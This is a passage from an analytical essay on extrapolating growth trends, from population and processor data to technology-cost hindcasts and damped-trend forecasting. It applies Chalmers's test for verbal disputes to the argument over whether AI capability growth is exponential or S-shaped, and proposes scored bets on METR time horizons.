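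Shortages don't seem to have slowed population growth, although *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the model's failure to its lack of a resource limit, an explanation that would support Verhulst's logistic curve. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) attributes past growth to medicine, hygiene and food production, which let more children survive. Once more survived, parents had fewer children, especially in cities and where contraception was available. UN demographers now expect population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, whereas a logistic curve levels off without declining.

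Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted governments to end the trend by holding population steady, and calculated that this meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The world birth rate is now slightly below that. Their forecast was explicitly conditional on growth continuing as before, so one could defend it in the same way as the IEA's projections.

It is also an awkward case for Lindy's law. In 1960 the authors pointed out that they were extending a record of almost two thousand years by only 4%. For a trend that is 1,958 years old, the law gives a 97% chance of lasting the 69 years to doomsday. But this trend could not last that long, because the curve reaches infinity at doomsday and no population can be infinite. A forecaster has to consider where a trend would lead as well as how long it has lasted.

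Processor clock speed is a plainer example. Intel's 8080 of 1974 ran at 2 megahertz and its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 at 3.8 gigahertz, a 1,900-fold increase in thirty years. Twenty more years at that pace would have raised the speed to almost 600 gigahertz, but Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached only 6.2 gigahertz. Raising the speed further produced more heat than designers could remove at a reasonable cost, so they used the extra transistors to add processor cores.

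The continuation rule did well for a different quantity on the same chips, the number of transistors. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a test in which researchers fitted an exponential to processors' transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for 2014 to 2018 fell within the range predicted by the fit. The rule is incomplete when related quantities point to different forecasts, as they did for population. A forecaster in 1970 who extended accelerating population growth would have been badly wrong, while one who extended a falling birth rate would have made more accurate forecasts than the UN in many countries.

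Predictions of continued exponential growth and of levelling-off both proved wrong for Wikipedia. The English edition doubled in about a year to reach one million articles in March 2006, and editors at first described its growth as exponential. The next doubling took 18 months, and the one after that almost five years. The S-shaped Gompertz curve that replaced the exponential correctly implied a slowdown, but one version of it levelled off at about 4.4 million articles, and the count passed seven million in 2025.

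### Why a list of errors has no error rate

These cases don't show how often either kind of forecast fails, because that would require dividing the failures by all forecasts of the same kind, and nobody has counted those. Three premature forecasts of a plateau are compatible with an error rate of 1% or 99%. Correct forecasts of a slowdown are too unremarkable to be included in lists of famous predictions.

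Repeated forecasts also distort the record. Suppose that a trend lasts exactly twenty years. At the end of every year, one person predicts that it will last at least another year and another predicts that it won't. The first is right 19 times out of 20 and the second only once, though neither needs to know anything about the process. Critics of the *World Energy Outlook* can point to so many failed projections partly because the IEA made new ones every year during a single long-lived trend.

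The first person's record depends on the length of her forecasts. With the same trend and the same rule, she would have been right 75% of the time if she had always predicted five more years, 50% with ten years, and 25% with fifteen. The claim that "betting on continuation usually works" therefore means little unless the length of the forecasts is given.

Researchers have measured the accuracy of forecasts over specified periods for whole groups of trends, some in technology costs and others in business and economic statistics. The results for the two kinds of trend tend to support different conclusions about whether to predict continuation or levelling-off.

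### The cost of technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues assembled cost records for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They included every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, in units whose meaning stayed the same over time. The records run from 10 to 39 years. They tested forecasts by hindcasting. For each year in a record, they fitted a curve to the data up to that year, used it to forecast the later years, and measured the error on a logarithmic scale.

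They tried six formulas. One is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost declines exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Others use the current year's production or combine several causes. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The other five did about equally well, with Wright's law slightly ahead.

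The two laws nearly tied because production itself had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If total production grows by a constant percentage a year, then a constant percentage fall in cost with each doubling of production is also a constant percentage fall each year, and the two laws describe the same curve. They would differ only if production stopped growing exponentially. A forecaster who extends a cost trend is therefore often extending a production trend too, without mentioning it.

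The errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the typical error grew from a factor of two to a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this growth with a model. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: every year it moves by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. To forecast, they took the average yearly change over the last m years and extended it. For a forecast n years ahead, the average squared error should then be proportional to

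n + n²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from estimating the trend from only m years of data. A small mistake in the slope causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of the error one year ahead.

| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 years | Trend estimated from 16 years |
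|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, reaching up to 20 years ahead and mostly using five years of past data. The errors grew at the predicted rate but were larger than the simplest version of the model predicted, so they added a tendency for one year's shock to carry over into the next. Using more past data reduced the errors, as one would expect if the trends were fairly stable. Some trends did change abruptly, but not by enough or often enough to ruin the forecasts.

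Up to 11 years ahead, the forecast errors showed no significant bias. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test this. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports that in a 2021 test on six energy technologies, costs fell faster than either expert judgement or formulas had predicted.

Farmer and Lafond expected the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013, to keep falling by about 10% a year. That implies about $0.15 in 2030, but their method gives a 95% range from roughly $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The same formula gives a chance of about 25% that they would cost more after one year. The effect of a steady trend accumulates faster than the effect of shocks, so over a longer period the direction of the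 price change is easier to predict, even though the price itself is harder to predict.

This is good evidence for the continuation rule, but the choice of sample makes the rule look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record. The 13 included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, as well as crude oil, petrol and maize. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond say that their basic results don't depend on which series they include, and their model would still describe the size of the errors for a cost with no overall trend. But their sample can't show how often a promising technology fails to get cheaper. Both studies also omit products that disappeared before anyone had recorded ten years of costs.

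Experts don't necessarily do better on cases outside the sample. Farmer and Lafond cite work showing that, for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three.

### Forecasting competitions and the damped trend

In forecasting competitions, researchers hold back the last part of each series in a large collection and compare how well different methods predict it. Spyros Makridakis organised the best-known ones, the M competitions. The first had 1,001 series, including company and industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. All methods were much less accurate when predicting more than a few steps ahead, and those that extended a straight line typically overshot.

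Everette Gardner worked for the US Navy on stocks of repair and maintenance parts, where, as Gardner recalls, forecasts of demand that are too high usually lead to excess stock. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a remedy. If S is the current level and T is the current change per period, their forecast m periods ahead is

S + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ)T

If φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line. If φ is below 1, each step adds less than the one before. With φ at 0.9, the forecast eighteen steps ahead adds 7.6 times the current change instead of 18 times, and no forecast, however far ahead, adds more than nine times that change. The method sets φ for each series from past data. Values above 1 would produce exponential growth, which the authors thought "probably a dangerous option" in an automatic system.

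They tested the damped method and its straight-line version on all 1,001 series. The table shows the average percentage error.

| Steps ahead | Damped trend | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All lengths | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Damping did no harm at short range and helped more at longer range. The median error fell much less, from 8.8% to 8.4%, so the method helped mainly by avoiding some very large errors. Gardner and McKenzie later found that damping also improved forecasts of seasonal data, especially at long range. In *Exponential smoothing*, a review of the field, Gardner concluded that a damped trend applied to every series was still difficult to beat.

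These results strongly support the view that trends usually bend, but a step in most of the series is short. Forecasts stopped at 18 months for monthly data, two years for quarterly data and six years for yearly data. Only the monthly series reach the last rows of the table. The results give little indication of whether a trend will last twenty years.

Damping did not help everywhere. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The method damped only about a fifth of these and did no better than the straight line. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were much more erratic, and improved those forecasts. A rival system that damped every trend had a low median error but made some extremely large errors because it fell far behind the series that kept climbing.

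In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2011) found the same difference in the 3,003 series of a later competition. Their method damped 84% or 70% of the series, depending on how they set the starting values. Among yearly series, 29% or 43% kept an undamped trend, compared with 5% or 21% of monthly ones. Often, an early trend gradually died out. The percentages show that trends in ordinary business data seldom look permanent, but they describe the best fit to past data and don't show that damping improved each forecast.

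The competitions also tested a milder claim than the one in dispute over exponential charts. They compared the damped trend with a straight line, on which growth already slows in percentage terms. Where a straight line overshot a rising series, an exponential would have overshot it further. But a damped forecast assumes only a slight slowing, by an amount that depends on how steady the series has been, unlike an S-curve with a guessed ceiling.

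Whether to damp a trend therefore depends on the kind of trend. For one company's sales over the next year and a half, where the recent trend may be mostly noise, forecasters should expect some fading by default. For the cost of a manufactured product with a long, steady record, constant percentage change is a sound central forecast, provided the range around it widens according to the formula. Neither collection offers much evidence about a young trend that is both steady and very fast.

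### How far ahead the forecast reaches

In the technology data, the choice of formula made little difference to the size of the errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when Moore's law overestimated progress, Wright's law usually did too, by a similar amount. Nagy and colleagues found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. By contrast, the table above shows that the typical error is six to nine times as large for forecasts twenty years ahead as for forecasts one year ahead.

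Forecasts of world population show when the choice of curve starts to matter. The forecasts below all start from the doomsday formula's values for 1960, a population of 2.8 billion growing at 1.5% a year. The logistic curve's ceiling of 12 billion is only for illustration. All figures are in billions.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbola | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
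| 1980 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 27 | 7.9 |

For 1970, the three forecasts are within 2% of each other and all more than 10% too low, because they start from population and growth figures that are too low. Better census data would have improved these ten-year forecasts more than a better theory of growth. For 2000, the hyperbola comes closest, although its mechanism had already failed. For 2020, it is more than three times too high, and the exponential is the least bad.

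The number of years ahead is also a poor way to compare forecasts of slow and fast trends. Most of the 53 technologies became cheaper by 10% a year or less. At 7% a year, a 20-year forecast covers about two halvings of the cost. Only five technologies fell by 30% a year or more: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a cost fell, the larger its random shocks tended to be. METR's measure of AI has doubled every seven months or less, which is faster than any of the 53 costs fell, so a two-year forecast of it covers more than three doublings.

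## Which part of the dispute is about words

The choice of curve makes little difference to a forecast over short periods, yet people argue about it somewhat heatedly. They may partly be arguing about what to call the curve. Philosophers have studied such disputes, and one of their methods can help show how much disagreement remains when people stop using the key words.

### A test for verbal disputes

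David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. The onlookers agree on how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

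Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises only because the parties disagree about what a word in the sentence means. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. If one onlooker thought the animal was a mouse, the onlookers could have a factual dispute over the same sentence.

People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination" that doesn't ask them to:

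1. Bar the contested word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably about the word alone.

Roughly, a sentence is part of the original dispute if reasonable people who agreed on whether it was true would then settle the original dispute too. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. People arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree on everything else about it. If the sentence they still disagree about contains another word that they may be using differently, they can drop that word too.

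Yudkowsky (2008) had already described the same method in *Taboo Your Words* and named it after a party game. Two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound in an empty forest can stop using the word "sound". One then says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, the other says that nobody hears it, and both are right. Yudkowsky also uses the method to expose false agreement. He guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years. If they had to describe what they expect to see without using that term, they might describe very different things.

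The method can mislead when a language has no other words for the matter. If "good" were a language's only moral word, people who barred it couldn't state even a real moral disagreement. Chalmers makes an exception for such cases. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, thinks the exception exempts philosophers too easily, because they typically argue in their most basic terms. Growth curves don't raise this problem, since an equation can replace the word "exponential".

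In a doctoral thesis on contested terms, Vermeulen objects that barring a word helps the people in one conversation, but everyone else goes on using it in several senses, so the confusion returns. Vermeulen therefore wants people to decide what the word should mean based on what they need it for. For example, when scientists and traditionalists disagreed over whether whales were fish, the answer mattered to the law as well as to biology, and they could have split the word into "biological fish" and "legal fish".

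Vermeulen is right about the wider debate, and Chalmers himself accepts that words matter in laws, contracts and politics. But "exponential" already has a settled mathematical meaning, and people only have to keep to it. "Capability" needs Vermeulen's treatment more. Even if two people stop saying "exponential", one may still use "capability" for test scores and the other for economic effects, and the shape of the curve depends on which meaning they choose.

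### The slogans without their key words

Suppose Anna says AI progress is exponential and Ben says it is an S-curve. They agree to avoid both terms, along with "sigmoid", "logistic" and "plateau", and to say instead what they expect to happen.

Each of them might mean one of two things. The table shows which combinations are compatible.

| | Ben: growth will end some day | Ben: growth will end before the level that matters |
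|---|---|---|
| Anna: the doubling time will stay about the same up to that level | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Anna: the doubling time will stay the same forever | Incompatible | Incompatible |

Almost nobody holds the view in the bottom row. If Anna is talking about a stated range and Ben about the whole future, they can both be right, and their dispute is about words. They disagree about the facts if Ben thinks growth will end within Anna's range. People often defend the reply that all exponentials become S-curves in the left-hand column's sense, which is nearly certain, but then draw the conclusion that would follow from the right-hand column's sense.

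Chalmers's test for whether one disagreement is part of another can help identify what Anna and Ben disagree about. Suppose Ben learned that the ceiling was a thousand times higher than the level Anna cares about, and that growth would not slow before reaching that level. If he withdrew his objection, he and Anna had been disagreeing about the ceiling. If he answered that it was still an S-curve, he had only been claiming that growth ends, which Anna never denied.

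Some disputes about curves are only about words, even when both sides have all the numbers. Cohnitz repeats an example in which an American says that more than seven billion people live on earth and a German denies it, because the German word *Billion* means a million million. They have the same number of people in mind. Knoll reports that philosophers widely agree on two conditions for a merely verbal dispute: the parties don't disagree about the subject itself, and they use at least one key expression differently. Both conditions would hold if two people with the same readings argued about whether the first five years of the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 were exponential growth or the bottom of an S-curve.

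The opposite mistake may do more harm, because people who use the same word have no reason to look for a disagreement. Hartmann and Larsen, for example, both expected a sigmoid but put its ceiling at very different heights. On whether a takeoff is possible, Larsen was closer to someone who says "exponential" than to Hartmann.

### Five disagreements that remain

At least five questions can still divide people who have given up both words.

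| Disagreement | Type | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ceiling lies, relative to the level that matters | Factual | Knowledge of what limits the process |
| When growth slows | Factual | Later measurements on an agreed scale |
| Whether new drivers arrive in time | Factual | Evidence about current research and who pays for it |
| What to assume in ignorance | Methodological | The record of each rule on trends chosen in advance |
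| Who owes an argument | Practical | Agreement on what the forecast is for and what each mistake would cost |

The height of the ceiling is a fact about the world, but which level of capability matters depends on a person's purposes. An employer may care about systems that can do a week's work alone, and a government about systems that can run a research laboratory. So two people could agree on the ceiling and still disagree about whether AI will get far enough to worry about.

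Anna and Ben may also have to bar the word "slowing". Percentage growth can fall while absolute growth rises, so "growth is slowing" can be true of a year in percentage terms and false in absolute terms. They could ask instead whether the doubling time is longer than it was a year ago.

The phrase "the trend" causes similar confusion when people discuss new sources of gains. One critic of exponential charts thinks it should have been obvious that making language models larger would stop being enough to produce gains, and that developers would have to look elsewhere. A defender could reply that the trend continued, because AI systems kept improving. The critic means gains from scale and the defender means gains from all sources, so both could be right. They would still have to find out whether the next source of gains will arrive before the present ones run out.

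Anna and Ben could agree on every measurement and every known limit and still give different probabilities, because Anna starts from a rule such as Lindy's law and Ben from the assumption that trends usually bend. Facts about AI alone don't determine which starting point is better, but the choice isn't a matter of taste, since they can compare how well such rules have predicted other trends. To do that, they first have to agree on which trends resemble AI, and they may not.

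Alexander wants people who predict a plateau to explain why, while critics of exponential charts want an explanation from people who leave the plateau out. This burden of argument matters when somebody has to act before the evidence arrives, because whoever doesn't have to argue gets their way in the meantime. If Anna and Ben only wanted to make accurate predictions, the burden would fall on them equally, and each would owe the other a probability and some reasons.

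One defender of exponential forecasts concluded that someone who doesn't know when growth will end must prepare equally for an end tomorrow and an end after AI has turned the universe into paperclips. "Equally" is too strong, because how much to prepare for each outcome depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and whether preparation would help. People who agree about the likelihood may still disagree about the other two, which makes the dispute practical.

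### A ceiling a thousand times higher

A disagreement about the ceiling can sound enormous and still make little difference. On a logistic curve that starts at y₀, far below its ceiling L, the inflection point comes after about

log₂(L/y₀)

doubling times. Multiplying the ceiling by M therefore delays the inflection point by log₂M doubling times. If M is 1,000, this is 9.97, or about ten. In the earlier example, raising the ceiling from 1,000 to a million moves the inflection point from year ten to year twenty.

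Two people whose estimates of the ceiling differ by a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, may disagree by only a few years about when growth will begin to flatten. Ten doublings take 3.3 years if the doubling time is four months and 5.8 years if it is seven months.

They may be even closer on when AI reaches a particular level. The next table starts from a time horizon of 12 hours, about what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, and assumes logistic growth that would double the horizon every four months if there were no ceiling. The last column gives the time until the horizon reaches a month of work (167 hours).

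| Ceiling | Months to the inflection point | Months to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 150 hours | 14 | Never |
| 200 hours | 16 | 25 |
| 1,000 hours | 25 | 16 |
| 10,000 hours | 39 | 15 |
| 1 million hours | 65 | 15 |
| None | Never | 15 |

Even a ceiling that certainly exists can be irrelevant to a level well below it. Raising the ceiling from 1,000 hours to a million delays the inflection point by 40 months, but the one-month horizon arrives only one month earlier. For someone who cares about month-long tasks, either ceiling is much the same as none. But raising the ceiling from 150 hours to 200 changes the forecast for the one-month horizon from never to about two years.

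But a very high ceiling may not stay remote for long. A million hours is about 500 years of one person's working time, and on these assumptions the time horizon would reach half that ceiling in about five and a half years. Forecasters can safely ignore the ceiling when predicting next year, but not when making a ten-year plan.

One forecaster made a similar point about computing power, arguing that the limit AI developers eventually hit might be very close or as far off as a data centre that uses all the energy of a star. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 58 doublings above a data centre that draws one gigawatt. If power use doubled every year, it would reach that level in 58 years. The forecaster concluded that small choices in how to extend a trend can put the predicted limit anywhere in this range.

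The sums depend on the doubling time staying the same until the ceiling is near. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40. If each took 10% more time, they would take 64 months. The 38-month gap is almost as large as the effect of raising the ceiling a thousandfold. Before Anna and Ben argue about where the doublings will stop, they should therefore find out whether they expect them to get faster or slower.

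### What readers take from a chart

People who expect the same future may want to chart it differently. In one online argument, a participant tried to separate the question of whether charts of exponential growth mislead the public from the question of whether an exponential is useful for predicting the near future. The participant thought the answer to both was yes, and asked a critic of such charts whether they still disagreed.

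They still disagreed, because the critic wanted forecasters to explain why they thought growth was far from its end. But by then they were no longer arguing about the word "exponential", so the attempt to separate the questions had worked.

The critic mainly worried that readers who see a rising line will assume it never stops, and make bad decisions about their money and their lives. Others worried about the opposite mistake, because a plateau has to be drawn at some height and readers may take that height as a prediction even if the author chose it to fit the page.

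S-curves on ordinary axes tend to have nearby ceilings, whatever their authors believe, because a distant ceiling makes past growth too small to see. Suppose that a quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling. On a chart 10 cm tall that includes the ceiling, all past growth fits into the bottom millimetre. An author who wants the history to be visible has to draw the ceiling much lower or leave it out.

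One commenter, who often wants to persuade people that AI is improving faster than they think, would choose an exponential curve if limited to a single picture. In conversation, the same commenter says that progress must level off at some point, but that this could be several orders of magnitude above human ability. A picture could also show the plateau, with a break in the vertical axis and a label marking the top as far beyond what the viewer had imagined.

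The critic had some sympathy with this. A politician who sees the curve flatten may feel less need to act, even if the dangers come before the flat part. But the critic said such a chart is "crafted to convince someone" and is no longer an accurate model. This is a fair complaint, although it applies equally to a chart drawn with a low plateau to calm people down.

A logarithmic axis solves most of the problem. Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours is 14.4 doublings above GPT-2's two seconds. A ceiling a thousand times higher is another ten doublings up, so the measurements would still fill about 59% of the height. The author could draw several possible ceilings on one chart, mark the level that matters and end the time axis at the last year of the forecast. Readers would need to know that a straight line means a constant doubling time, which the author could note beside the chart.

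The two sides also disagreed about how common the misleading charts are. The critic reported that exponential models with no mention of an end appeared every week. One defender answered that essentially everyone acknowledges the limits of these models, but allowed that the critic might have a point about *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that extends AI trends. Nobody had counted the charts or had evidence about what readers conclude from them. A researcher could easily test what readers conclude by showing the same data to two randomly chosen groups, one with a curve that climbs off the page and one with a curve that flattens, and asking both groups when growth will slow and how high it will get.

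### From a slogan to a bet

The $250 bet mentioned earlier, on the length of tasks AI systems can do, was with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The defender who made it expected growth to be considerably slower than exponential, and according to that defender, *AI 2027* predicts faster than exponential growth. If someone had asked the two bettors whether progress would be exponential, both could have said no while still disagreeing widely about how fast it would be.

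Even the critic of exponential charts approved of the bet as a way to quantify a disagreement. A bet also settles who has the burden of proof, at least between the bettors, because whoever is wrong has to pay.

"More slowly than an exponential" is imprecise unless it comes with a doubling time. If the time horizon is 12 hours in February 2026, two years later it would be about 129 hours if it doubled every seven months, and 768 hours if it doubled every four months. If METR then measured 300 hours, growth would have been faster than the first exponential and slower than the second, so the winner of the bet would depend on which doubling time the bettors had chosen beforehand.

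They could avoid choosing one by comparing growth in the second year with growth in the first. This is closer to what "slower than exponential" means, but it is very sensitive to measurement error. With a constant doubling time of four months, the yearly readings would be 12, 96 and 768 hours. If METR's middle reading were 192 hours, twice the correct value, growth would appear to be sixteenfold in the first year and fourfold in the second. The person who bet on a slowdown would win even though growth had not slowed. Errors of a factor of two are normal for these measurements.

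Naming one level and one date is safer. A claim that someone can score needs a quantity, a range, a date and a probability. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

| | Anna, who says "it is exponential" | Ben, who says "it is an S-curve" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | METR's 50% time horizon for the best released system | The same |
| Range | From 12 hours to at least 167 hours | The same |
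| Date | By the end of February 2028 | The same |
| Probability that it happens | 70% | 25% |

They should also agree on what to do if METR doesn't have enough long tasks to measure a horizon of 167 hours, since it already considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. They might name another test in advance, or agree to call off the bet in that case.

With these probabilities, both should be happy to bet $250 at even odds. Anna expects to gain $100 on average and Ben $125. If Ben had also said 70%, they would have had nothing to bet on, whatever they called the curve. He could say 70% and "S-curve" without contradicting himself if he thought the ceiling was 10,000 hours.

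A common way to score a probability is to square its distance from what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. If the time horizon reaches 167 hours by the deadline, Anna scores 0.09 and Ben 0.56. If it doesn't, she scores 0.49 and he scores 0.06. One result could easily be luck, so they would learn more from claims about several levels. If they gave similar probabilities for 40 hours but very different ones for 1,000, they would probably be disagreeing about the ceiling. A large gap at 40 hours would more likely come from a disagreement about the doubling time.
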